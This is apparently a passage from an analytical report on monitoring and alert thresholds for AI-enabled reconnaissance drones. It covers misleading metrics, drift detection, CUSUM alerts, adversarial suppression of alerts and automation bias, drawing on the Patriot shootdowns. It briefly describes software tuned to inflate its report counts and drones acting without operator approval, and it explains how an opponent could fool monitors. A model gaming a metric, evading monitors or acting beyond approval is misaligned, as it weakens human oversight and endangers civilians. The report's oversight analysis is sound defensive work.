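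Attrition rates also reveal little about platforms that nobody expects back. A one-way attack drone has an attrition rate of 100% when everything works. Even the example fleet's commander might knowingly sacrifice a drone to confirm an urgent location. Before take-off, planners can record what the mission must achieve and whether losing the drone is acceptable. Staff can then use a more useful measure, the number of drones lost before they finished the task.

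Low losses may only mean that the drones are doing less of the difficult work. Suppose an update makes them turn for home as soon as the signal weakens. Attrition falls from 5% to 1%, but a third of the searches end early and the artillery has to rely on older information. An update authority that looks only at attrition would consider the update a success, but comparing completed searches as well would reveal the problem.

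The most serious software error may not cause the loss of a drone. If the recognition model mistakes a family's car for a military vehicle, the drone reports it, flies home and is recorded as a safe return. The new software version in the example misplaces more targets than the old one, but could have the same attrition rate. A unit that reviews its software only when losses rise could keep shelling the wrong places for months.

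### When more reported targets means worse software

Mission success can be a misleading measure of the software, because the easiest success to count for a reconnaissance drone is a reported target, whether or not the report is right.

A hypothetical test set has 1,000 images, of which 100 contain a military vehicle. The current version reports 80 vehicles, and 76 of them are real. A candidate version with a lower reporting threshold reports 150, of which 90 are real. The candidate finds 14 more real vehicles, but its false reports rise from four to 60. Judging by the number of reports alone would make it look almost twice as good.

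Precision and recall are two standard measures of this trade. Precision, the share of reports that are correct, falls from 95% to 60%, while recall, the share of real vehicles that the software finds, rises from 76% to 90%. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is much less useful here because a model that never reported anything would score 90% on this test set. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) makes the same point with a terrorism predictor that always forecasts no attack and is almost perfectly accurate. It also cautions against scores that give precision and recall equal weight, because the two aren't equally important in most real missions. Testers need to ask the people who use the reports how many false ones they would accept to find one more vehicle.

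The problem gets worse if engineers tune the software to raise the number of reports, because the easiest way to do that is to lower the threshold. The artillery officer then has more reports to judge, a larger share of them wrong, and less time for each, so some bad reports get through. If staff treat every approved report as correct and add it to the training data, a tractor approved by mistake becomes an example of a missile launcher, and the next version is likely to be more confident when it mistakes a tractor for a launcher. A successful strike doesn't correct the label, because the shells would destroy the target whether it was a tractor or a launcher.

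This sequence is inferred from how such models learn, not from a documented military case. But the guidebook does warn that the wrong metric can do more harm than no metric, and it advises testers to check that what the training process rewards matches the mission's goals. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also notes that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

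### Measures closer to the software's mistakes

Five other measures can help to show whether the software is making mistakes. Each needs a sensible denominator, and each has a blind spot.

Staff should divide the number of times operators override the software by the number of choices the operators could see and had time to reverse. Otherwise, jamming that hides half the choices would roughly halve the number of overrides and make the software look better. Operators don't override errors they fail to notice, so a low rate could mean that the software is good or that operators trust it too much. Operators can also override correct choices.

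To calculate the rate of confirmed misidentifications, staff divide the number of wrong reports by the number checked against independent evidence, such as later footage or a ground observer. They should choose the reports to check at random, because checking only doubtful ones overstates the error rate. They also need to check some images that produced no report, to find vehicles the model missed. This is slow work; if 3% of reports are wrong and staff check ten a week, they will find about one error every three weeks.

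The misidentification rate can rise even when the software is no worse. Suppose a model reports 90% of the military vehicles it sees and wrongly reports 1% of the civilian ones. On a stretch of front with 100 of each, it makes 90 correct reports and one false one. In a town with ten military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, it makes nine correct reports and ten false ones, so more than half its reports are wrong. An update might not be able to fix that quickly, and the commander may need to stop using the reports there.

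A near miss is an error that someone caught before it did harm, as when the artillery officer refuses a fire mission because the reported vehicle is parked at a clinic. The unit can count near misses per 100 reports. Near misses reveal dangerous errors before anyone is killed, but only if people are willing to report them. If a commander punishes those who do, the count will fall while the danger stays the same.

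Unfamiliar sensor inputs can give an earlier warning, because nobody has to know the right answer to detect them. The usual method, according to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook, is to compare the distribution of recent inputs with that of the data used to build and test the model. A simple version sorts images into categories. Suppose 70% of the training images show green fields, 25% bare ground and 5% snow, while last week's images were 10% green, 20% bare and 70% snow. The differences are 60, 5 and 65 percentage points. Half their sum is 65, so 65% of last week's images would have to change category to match the training distribution. Real systems can make similar comparisons using many numerical features of each image.

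A large difference is a sign of drift, but it doesn't prove that the model is making more mistakes, since it may work well in snow. The model can also make more mistakes when the difference is small. If an enemy starts moving ammunition in ordinary civilian trucks, last week's images may look just like the training data even though the right answers have changed. Only checking reports against other evidence would uncover this.

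The last measure is disagreement between software versions. Engineers run two versions on the same recorded images and calculate the share on which their answers differ. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) calls such comparisons differential testing and defines inconsistencies as indications of faulty behaviour. In the example, one version misplaces 1% of targets and the other 3%, so they must disagree on between 2% and 4%. Over 400 targets, a person would have eight to 16 cases to examine instead of all 400. Disagreement doesn't reveal which version is right, and a good update ought to disagree with the version whose faults it corrects. The method also misses errors that the versions share, which may be common if both learned from the same images.

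### The Pentagon's advice on monitoring

The Pentagon's two 2025 testing guidebooks treat monitoring as a continuation of testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many failures with grave consequences are very rare. If an error occurs once in 1,000 sorties, a fleet flying 40 sorties a week would meet it about once every 25 weeks. The guidebook recommends continuous monitoring through data logs, telemetry and user feedback, along with regular trials in realistic scenarios and "red teams" that deliberately try to make the system fail. Such trials can expose rare faults that a fleet may not meet by chance for a long time.

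The AI guidebook focuses more on whether programmes will still have people to do this work. Programmes often reduce or disband their test teams once an ordinary system is in service, but the guidebook recommends keeping the teams, tools and funding in place for systems that use machine learning. It includes questions about whether programmes have a process for tracking drift, measures good enough to support a decision to retrain, and the people and data to carry it out. These are sensible questions, but the guidebook leaves each programme to choose its own measures and doesn't specify how much drift is too much.

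Both guidebooks can apply to systems related to weapons. The autonomous systems guidebook covers military systems that act physically on their own, armed or not, but excludes decision aids that don't. It therefore covers a recognition model aboard a reconnaissance drone but probably not the same model on an artillery officer's laptop, which the AI guidebook would still cover.

To help diagnose failures, the autonomous systems guidebook recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which records what the software perceived and how it reached a decision. If a drone flew into a power line, engineers could find out whether the software failed to detect the line or detected it but chose a bad route. The first fault might call for a retrained recognition model and the second for new planning software. The guidebook acknowledges that this instrumentation adds cost and complexity and can produce an overwhelming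 amount of data. Designers also have to include it early because, according to the AI guidebook, detecting drift may require recording inputs and outputs that no single mission needs. On a cheap drone, the recording equipment uses money, weight and power that other parts also need, and the data are lost in a crash unless they leave the drone first.

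## Where should an alert threshold be set?

Lowering an alert threshold catches real problems sooner but causes more false alarms. A unit can't eliminate both false alarms and late alerts, but for a simple measure such as weekly losses, it can calculate how often each will happen. The example fleet illustrates this calculation, although losses are an imperfect measure of how well the software works. The fleet is invented, and its limits are illustrative rather than any armed force's rules.

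### Counting losses week by week

Suppose the unit alerts its commander in any week with five or more losses. If every sortie carries the same 5% risk and losses are independent, meaning that one loss doesn't change the chance of another, the chance of exactly k losses is the number of ways to pick k sorties out of the week's 40, multiplied by 0.05^k × 0.95^(40−k). This gives 12.85% for no losses, 27.06% for one, 27.77% for two, 18.51% for three and 9.01% for four. Together these make 95.2%, leaving a 4.8% chance of five or more losses, so the fleet would have a false alarm about once every 21 weeks.

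If the true loss rate doubles to 10%, the same calculation gives a 37% chance of five or more losses in a week. The rule therefore misses the doubling in 63% of weeks and takes 2.7 weeks on average to catch it.

A threshold that gives one fleet a false alarm every five months would give a headquarters watching 20 such fleets about one a week (20 × 4.8%). Most of the headquarters' alerts could also be false. Suppose a real doubling is present in 5% of weekly reports, or 50 out of 1,000. About 19 of those 50 (37%) would raise an alert, and so would about 46 of the other 950 (4.8%). Only 19 of the 65 alerts, or 29%, would be genuine.

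The 29% share of genuine alerts depends heavily on the assumption that real doublings are present in 5% of weeks. If they were present in 20% of weeks, perhaps because the enemy had just changed tactics or the unit had just installed an update, 66% of alerts would be genuine. The same five losses therefore deserve more attention in the week after an update than in a quiet month.

The weakest assumption is that drones are lost independently. Suppose they fly in eight groups of five, and an ambush destroys either a whole group or none of it. If each group has a 5% chance of being destroyed in a given week, the fleet still loses an average of two drones a week, but the chance of losing at least five is now the chance of losing at least one group, which is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%. This makes the false-alarm rate seven times higher than it was under independence. A unit can reduce this problem by counting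 separate incidents instead of drones and recalculating the baseline to match. It should still report a mass shoot-down to the commander at once, because losing five drones together matters whatever the statistical test shows.

The baseline rate may also be wrong. If the unit estimated its 5% from ten weeks of flying, it saw about 20 losses in 400 sorties, and the true rate could easily be 7%. At 7%, five or more losses occur in about 15% of weeks, so false alarms would come about every seven weeks instead of every 21.

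### Keeping a running total

A weekly count also leaves out losses from earlier weeks. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar method from industrial quality control, the Shewhart chart, which compares only the latest observation or batch with a limit. This gives the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens, but it loses the information in earlier batches. If the example fleet loses four drones a week for four weeks, the five-loss rule never triggers, even though a healthy fleet has only about a 0.04% chance of losing four or more drones every week for four weeks.

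A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test keeps a running total of the evidence. After each sortie, it divides the probability of the outcome at a 10% loss rate by its probability at 5%, and adds the logarithm of the result to the total. A loss raises the total by 0.693 (ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693), and a survival lowers it by 0.054 (ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054). The total never falls below zero, so a long run of survivals can't hide a later rise in losses. Hospitals use the same formula to monitor surgeons, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* explains.

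Suppose the unit alerts its commander when the total reaches 3. A week with two losses lowers the total by 0.67, unless it reaches zero first. A week with four losses raises it by 0.83, so four such weeks in a row trigger an alert, which the weekly count would never do. The fleet's six-loss week might not trigger an alert by itself. Starting from zero, the total passes 3 if no more than 21 drones return safely between the first loss and the last, or if no more than eight return safely during a run of five losses. If the losses are more spread out, the total stays below 3.

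The standard approximation for the time between false alarms uses the average change per sortie, which is 0.05 × 0.693 − 0.95 × 0.054 = −0.0167 at the normal loss rate. With a limit of 3, the average wait for a false alarm is (e^3 − 3 − 1)/0.0167 ≈ 963 sorties, or 24 weeks. At the doubled rate, the average change is +0.0207, and the average wait for detection is (3 + e^−3 − 1)/0.0207 ≈ 99 sorties, or 2.5 weeks.

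These figures assume that the total stops exactly at 3, but each loss raises it by 0.693, so it usually jumps past the limit. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) includes a term for this overshoot. Correcting for it gives the example fleet a false alarm about every 32 weeks and detects a doubling of the loss rate in about 2.8 weeks. The table uses these corrected figures for the running total. Its figures for the weekly count are based on the loss rate doubling at the start of a week.

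| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more losses in a week | 7 weeks | 1.7 weeks |
| 5 or more | 21 weeks | 2.7 weeks |
| 6 or more | 72 weeks | 4.8 weeks |
| 7 or more | 295 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Running total reaches 2 | 9 weeks | 1.7 weeks |
| Running total reaches 3 | 32 weeks | 2.8 weeks |
| Running total reaches 4 | 95 weeks | 4.0 weeks |
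| Running total reaches 5 | 270 weeks | 5.2 weeks |

A limit of 3 detects a doubling about as fast as the five-loss rule, with a third fewer false alarms. The advantage is much larger for a unit that wants very few false alarms. Waiting for seven losses in a week takes ten weeks on average to detect a doubling, while a running total with a similar false-alarm rate takes about five. Reynolds and Stoumbos similarly concluded in 1999 that a case-by-case cumulative sum detects changes substantially faster than the usual chart of grouped results.

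The weekly count still has the advantage that a tired officer can check it on a whiteboard. A unit could reasonably use both, provided it works out their combined false-alarm rate.

### Choosing a limit for real missions

Formulas like these assume a known baseline and equal risk on every sortie. Simulation can relax the second assumption. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* recommends simulating many records in which nothing has gone wrong, noting the highest total in each, and setting the limit so that only an acceptable share of those totals exceed it. A drone unit could do the same with its own mix of missions, but it can't always match its target false-alarm rate exactly. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) points out that, with yes-or-no data, the total moves in jumps, so some rates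 can't be achieved.

People can easily misread the limits because the risk of a false alarm accumulates for as long as the chart runs. *Severe head injury in children*, a study of intensive care in England and Wales, used limits of 2.9 and 4.6 to test whether the odds of death had doubled, and associated them with error rates of 5% and 1%. An officer who borrowed the 2.9 figure might wrongly conclude that a limit of about 3 carries a 5% risk of a false alarm. With a false alarm every 32 weeks on average, the example fleet has about an 80% chance of at least one in a year.

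Hospitals also adjust for some patients being more likely to die, and the same adjustment helps when missions differ in danger. The fleet in an earlier example had a 2% loss rate on routine sorties and 14% on dangerous ones. If its commander switches to ten routine and 30 dangerous sorties a week, five or more losses will occur in about 45% of weeks, even if nothing is wrong with the drones. A risk-adjusted total that tests for doubled odds would subtract 0.020 when a drone survives a routine sortie and 0.131 when it survives a dangerous one. A loss would add 0.673 on a routine sortie and 0.562 on a dangerous one. Planners would have to record each mission's expected risk before take-off, or somebody could explain away a bad week by deciding afterwards that the missions had been dangerous.

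Even a good test takes longer to detect rarer errors. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* gives an example from maternity care, where about 0.6% of babies born to first-time mothers had low scores on a standard check of newborn health. With a limit of 1, the chart gave a false alarm about every 1,730 births and took about 710 births to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a low score.

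The example fleet would have similar trouble with its new software version, which misplaces 3% of targets instead of 1%. By the simple approximation with a limit of 3, staff would need to check about 156 reports to detect the difference. At ten checks a week, that might take about 16 weeks, whereas staff can notice a doubling in lost drones within a month.

### Twenty fleets or one software version?

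When a headquarters watches many fleets, a limit that suits each one separately produces too many alerts in total. The usual measure of how often false alarms occur is the average run length to false alarm, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the expected number of observations before an alarm when no change has occurred. With a limit of 3 for each of 20 fleets, the headquarters would get a false alarm every 1.6 weeks. A limit of about 5.6 would reduce this to one every six months, but the headquarters would then take about six weeks to detect a doubling in any one fleet, twice as long as with a limit of 3. This is a fairly good trade-off because false alarms become 16 times rarer.

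The headquarters can detect a fault much faster if it is in software that all 20 fleets share, because together they fly 800 sorties a week. A single running total for the software version, with the same limit of 5.6, would still give one false alarm every six months but would detect a doubling of losses across all the fleets in about two days. A faulty update tends to affect many fleets at once, so keeping totals by software version could be one of the most useful things a headquarters does. It still needs totals for each fleet, because a doubling in one fleet raises the combined weekly losses only from 40 to 42, which is too small a change to notice quickly.

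However, pooling makes the independence problem worse. A storm or an enemy offensive can raise losses in many fleets on the same day, and the rise in the total would then look like a fault in the version they share. Flying the old and new versions side by side would help here too.

### Weighing a false alarm against a missed problem

Any choice between five losses and six, or between limits of 3 and 5.6, implies a judgment about how to weigh different harms. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual article about civilian operations, recommends making this judgment explicit by setting thresholds as a trade-off among missed detections, false alarms, delay and human reviewers' workload. It gives no formula, but a simple one follows from comparing average harms.

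Let p be the probability, given the evidence so far, that there is a real problem. If the system stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_missed, where C_missed is the harm that a prompt alert would have prevented. If it alerts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a needless alert, including staff time, cancelled flights and any damage to people's trust in the next one. Alerting is the cheaper choice when p × C_missed is greater than (1 − p) × C_false. Rearranging gives the rule to alert when

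p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

Suppose that, for cheap drones, a needless investigation costs as much as one drone, and leaving a doubled loss rate alone for another week costs as much as two. The system should then alert when p, the probability that the loss rate has doubled, exceeds 1/(1 + 2), or about 33%.

To turn losses into a probability, start with the assumption that a real doubling is present in 5% of weeks, which makes the odds 1 to 19. Exactly six losses are about 10.2 times as likely at the doubled rate as at the normal one, so the odds become 10.2 to 19, and p is 35%. Exactly five losses are 4.8 times as likely, which gives 20%. With these costs, the unit should alert at six losses but not at five. (The earlier figure of 29% was an average over all weeks with five or more losses.)

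If the possible harm is shells landing on an occupied house, and that is 1,000 times as bad as a needless investigation, the threshold falls to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. But under the same assumptions, p is 2.6% after an ordinary two-loss week and 0.6% even after a week with no losses, so the rule would trigger an alert every week.

A sensible reading of that result is that when the possible harm is great enough, the unit should check without waiting for evidence of trouble. It needs a standing check, such as the artillery officer's review of each fire mission, and a measure that tracks the harm much more directly than drone losses do. One confirmed report of a civilian building identified as a military target should reach the commander immediately, without waiting for 156 checks to establish a trend.

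The exact ratio hardly affects this conclusion. If harm to civilians counted as only 100 times as bad as a needless investigation, the threshold would be 1%, still below the 2.6% that follows a normal week. The formula therefore doesn't require anyone to put an exact value on a life. It should be used only to decide when to involve a person, never to decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable.

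It also treats each alert separately, which is a weakness in practice. If a unit can investigate two alerts a week, the third is far more disruptive than the first, because it takes people away from the other two. Less disruptive responses help. A unit that grounds its fleet at every alert can't sustain a threshold of 1%, but it might well be able to if a second analyst only has to spend a minute looking at an image.

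### Graded alerts

The right threshold depends on how burdensome the response is, so a system with several responses should have a threshold for each. In the example unit, the software custodian could check the version and battery records when the running total reaches 2, notify the commander at 3, and notify the update authority at 5. Based on the table, false alarms would occur about every 9 weeks at the first threshold, every 32 at the second and every 270 at the third. A confirmed civilian misidentification would trigger the top-level response immediately, whatever the total.

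Dai and colleagues propose a broadly similar series of escalating responses. A breach of a hard threshold would narrow what the system may do, a persistent breach would return it to a more conservative policy, and a sustained high-risk state would require human authorization before the system commits to an action. They also want each step to have a named owner and a record of what triggered it. The suggestions are sensible, but the article doesn't test them on a deployed system.

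*Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) proposes grading alerts by both the vision model's confidence that it has found a victim and how reliable the model seems in current conditions. The rules were developed for DroneResponse, the emergency drone system discussed earlier. If confidence is above a detection threshold, 0.4 in the paper's example, and the model seems reliable, the drone starts tracking the person and informs the operator. If confidence is above that threshold but the model seems unreliable, the drone sends a high-priority alert and asks permission before tracking. If confidence falls between a lower alert threshold and the detection threshold, the drone sends a low-priority alert and carries on with its task.

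In an example from Abraham and colleagues, a drone sights a possible victim in the snow with a confidence of 0.43. This is above the threshold of 0.4, but a separate reliability check finds that the training images contained too little snow, so the drone has to check with a human operator. The reliability check is valuable because, as they note, a model can be very confident and wrong when conditions differ from its training data. A confidence threshold alone would fail when drift makes it most necessary. They left experiments on the thresholds to future work, so 0.4 is an illustration and not a recommended value.

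Part of the proposal would need changing for military use. It says that when several drones raise alerts at once and the operator can't keep up, the drones with less urgent alerts should act without the operator until the operator is free. This may be right when rescuing someone from drowning, but a drone that supplies targets to artillery should probably hold a doubtful report until someone has looked at it.

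A more recent civilian system, described in *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (Kline, Katole and colleagues, 2025), grades its alerts by severity and duration. It is meant to warn drone pilots before a herd takes fright. The software calculates the share of visible animals with raised heads, and the pilot sets a threshold between 0.1 and 0.9. The indicator is green below half the threshold and yellow between half and the full threshold. Above the threshold it turns red and a chime sounds, and if the share stays there for more than ten seconds, a prompt starts to flash. A threshold of around 0.5 suits herds used to people, while unaccustomed herds need about 0.2.

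Kline and colleagues replayed seven recorded missions with a threshold of 0.3. The animals fled in four of them, and the software would have given the pilot an average of 51 seconds' warning. With a simulated pilot who responded within five seconds, the projected share of usable video was 82.8%, compared with 71.9% under manual flying. Replaying recordings can't establish whether an earlier response would have calmed the animals. The study supports the idea that a graded warning can arrive in time to be useful, but so few missions provide little evidence about false alarms and no evidence about how soldiers would respond under fire.

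### Starting an alert and clearing it

With a single limit, an alert can switch on and off repeatedly. Suppose the fleet's running total reaches 3.1 and triggers an alert. Two drones then return safely, the total falls to 2.99, and the alert ends. The next loss starts it again, and a commander who received all these messages would soon stop reading them.

The usual solution is hysteresis, using one limit to start an alert and a lower one to clear it. The fleet might start an alert at 3 and clear it only when the total falls below 1. At the normal loss rate, that fall would take about 120 sorties, or three weeks, and the commander would know throughout that the matter was still open. Abraham and colleagues include a hysteresis band in their design to filter out brief fluctuations. Hospital staff instead investigate after a signal and then restart the chart from zero. Restarting works well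 if the investigation finds and fixes the cause, but after a hurried investigation it only erases the evidence.

Designers can also require a reading to persist before it triggers an alert. The wildlife system raises an alert only after three video frames in a row exceed the threshold, and the simulated pilot resumed normal flight after five in a row below it. At 30 frames a second, three frames last a tenth of a second, so they will often contain the same shadow or the same misread animal. High readings on three separate flights would be much stronger evidence but would take much longer to collect.

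Clearing an alert should only stop the notifications. Whether the drone gets back any permission it lost is a separate decision.

### How many alerts can a headquarters use?

*Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) gives unusually detailed numbers on alerts from a US military research project. The project's software, developed at the research institute SRI International, monitored small Army units and warned their commanders when events threatened the plan or the soldiers. It compared location reports and sensor data with a machine-readable version of the plan, and could raise 13 types of alert, such as a unit out of position or a risk of friendly fire.

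The central idea was the "value of an alert", which weighed how useful the information was against how disruptive it would be to interrupt someone. A true and relevant fact might not be worth an alert if the commander already knew it or was dealing with something more urgent. Alerts had four priority levels, the highest of which, "flash", was mostly for threats to life. By default, the system evaluated a possible alert only when a unit was at least 150 metres out of position or 30 seconds late. It suppressed repeats for 90 seconds if they concerned the enemy and 120 seconds if they concerned friendly units. After 12 minutes, an old alert no longer held back a new one, because the commander might have forgotten it.

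Wilkins and colleagues tested the system on a simulated 13.5-hour operation, with the last 90 minutes simulated in full detail. More than 45,000 events arrived in that period. The system produced the following alerts.

| Level of command | Alerts | Of which flash | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion | 78 | 26 | 13.5 hours, with all but 5 in the last 90 minutes |
| Company | 36 | 14 | 90 minutes |
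| Platoon | 7 | 2 | 90 minutes |

During the detailed period, the battalion commander got an alert about every 74 seconds, while the platoon commander got one about every 13 minutes. The developers and their military experts judged fewer than 10% of the alerts, and none of the flash alerts, to be unwanted. They also concluded that the system had caught every important situation.

This is encouraging evidence that software can reduce thousands of events to a manageable list. But people involved in the project did the judging, the battle was simulated, and Wilkins and colleagues had no firm data on how many unwanted alerts would make a typical commander perform worse or switch the system off. The project used Sun Ultra 60 workstations, so it is a poor guide to what software can now detect, though its method of weighing an interruption against its benefit is less dated.

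Wilkins and colleagues mention a children's intensive care unit where 86% of alarms were false, and consider such a rate unacceptable on a battlefield. Under the earlier assumptions, 71% of the five-loss rule's alerts would also be false, but this is less of a problem because one fleet's commander would receive a false alarm only every five months. Staff should judge a threshold by the number of false alarms each person receives as well as by the share of alerts that are false.

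The Army system also gave no alert when casualties might cause a mission to fail. It monitored time and location, for which it had data. It is therefore a precedent for managing alerts, but not for setting an attrition threshold. The Pentagon's AI testing guidebook doesn't provide such a threshold either.

### Who sets the number, and when may it change?

The people closest to the mission know the most about local conditions, and both the Army system and the wildlife system let users adjust their thresholds. But a commander who needs the drones and is tired of alerts has an obvious reason to raise the limit. Raising it from five losses to seven would cut false alarms from one every 21 weeks to one every 295, but it would also cut the chance of noticing a doubled loss rate in a given week from 37% to 10%. The unit would welcome the drop in false alarms without noticing that it had become less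 likely to detect a real problem.

A reasonable arrangement would treat changes to an alert threshold like changes to a drone's autonomy. The update authority would set the initial threshold, using the tester's calculations and the commander's account of the consequences of false alarms. The commander could make it more sensitive at any time, but would need the update authority's agreement to make it less sensitive. For thresholds that protect civilians, the people who approve the drone's permissions should set the least sensitive value allowed, and a unit under pressure shouldn't be able to override it.

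Nobody should relax a limit while an alert is open, because it is too easy to find reasons why the latest losses don't count. Good times to review a limit are when the software version changes, when the kind of mission changes, or on a fixed date. Staff should record the old value, the new value and the reason before they see the next set of results.

Automatically recalculating the baseline can hide a gradual rise in losses. Suppose the system resets the "normal" loss rate every three months, and losses rise by a fifth each time. After a year they have more than doubled, but no quarter looks much worse than the one before. Keeping the original baseline on the chart alongside the recent one would make the rise visible.

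### When an opponent can influence the measure

An opponent in war may be able to affect losses, sensor readings or the flow of reports, and so cause false alarms or prevent real ones, a threat that hospital charts don't face. False alarms might lead a unit to ground healthy drones, replace good software or ignore later warnings. Missed alarms might leave a faulty or deceived model in service. The formulas above don't protect against either, because they treat errors as random.

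Requiring two measures to agree before an alert reduces false alarms but makes alerts easier to suppress. Suppose two independent measures each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given week. If either one can trigger an alert, the chance of a false alarm is nearly 10%, and an opponent needs to influence only one measure to cause it. If both must agree, the chance falls to 0.25%, but an opponent can prevent an alert by suppressing only one. It makes sense to let either measure trigger a response that takes little effort and can be reversed, such as a closer look. A software change should require more than an alert from any combination of measures, so that an opponent who can trigger alerts can't also choose when the software changes.

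Missing data should count as a warning too. The robot version of the system that Wilkins and colleagues built issued an alert when a robot failed to report for five seconds, and these alerts helped expose hardware and network faults. A drone that flies beyond radio contact would need a much longer limit, based on when it should next be able to report. Without a limit, the chart would look the same whether a drone had stopped reporting or had no problems to report.

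## How well do operators respond to alerts and recommendations?

A well-chosen alert threshold is useful only if the operator judges the alert well. In an update decision, the operator may see an alert, a suggested cause and a ready-made fix on one screen, and can easily accept or dismiss all three together. The closest evidence comes from experiments in identifying aircraft, two friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003 and field trials of large robot swarms. None of it involved approving software, so applying it to updates takes some inference.

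### Accepting bad advice and refusing good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to ignore a problem because the machine raised no alert. People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject advice they had good reason to trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

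*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) studied both tendencies in about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was correct.

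People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the overconfidence of people who know a little about a subject. The figure for the most knowledgeable is uncertain, because only 25 participants answered both of the AI knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, since some of the advice was right.

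Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the survey respondents switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about 18% for the survey respondents and 8% for the cadets, adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores.

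This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The cadets took the survey three years after the public did, when AI tools were more familiar. They were better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. They were also students rather than wartime operators, and they took the survey on a screen and received bonus marks for taking part.

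Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion far more common than bias, but that figure probably overstates distrust. They say they analysed only trials where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, yet their 516 cadet trials are almost exactly the number expected if they had included every easy round with AI advice (2,360 × ½ × 44% ≈ 519). If they did include every such round, the 45% counts people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

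The cadets' response to the adviser's credentials may be the most useful result for update decisions. They switched answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The young members of the public barely distinguished between the two. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, and preferring a tested adviser would be sensible in real life, but here the label alone influenced people who had learned to care about testing. An officer with similar training might give a lot of weight to the word "validated" beside a proposed update, even if the tests had little relevance to current conditions.

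### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Nine of the 11 US Patriot engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed allied aircraft and killed three people.

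The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the RAF inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. These were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was thought to have. The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

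Patriot then sent the Tornado an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no cockpit warning. A second, unencrypted code might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The crew fired, killing both airmen.

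The RAF inquiry estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the Army, gives the time as less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), though the two figures may measure different intervals. Even with a full minute, the crew had few ways to check what they saw. Waiting was probably their best option, since the inquiry thought that Patriot would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they would have had to do nothing while a missile apparently flew towards them. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising mistaken warnings.

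US Central Command concluded that the crew who shot down a Tornado jet had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a safeguard that commanders added in response. Units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. This was meant to give people a second look before each launch.

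The safeguard failed on 2 April, when two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command centre, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". Two interceptors were launched, killing one of the Navy pilots, Lt. Nathan White.

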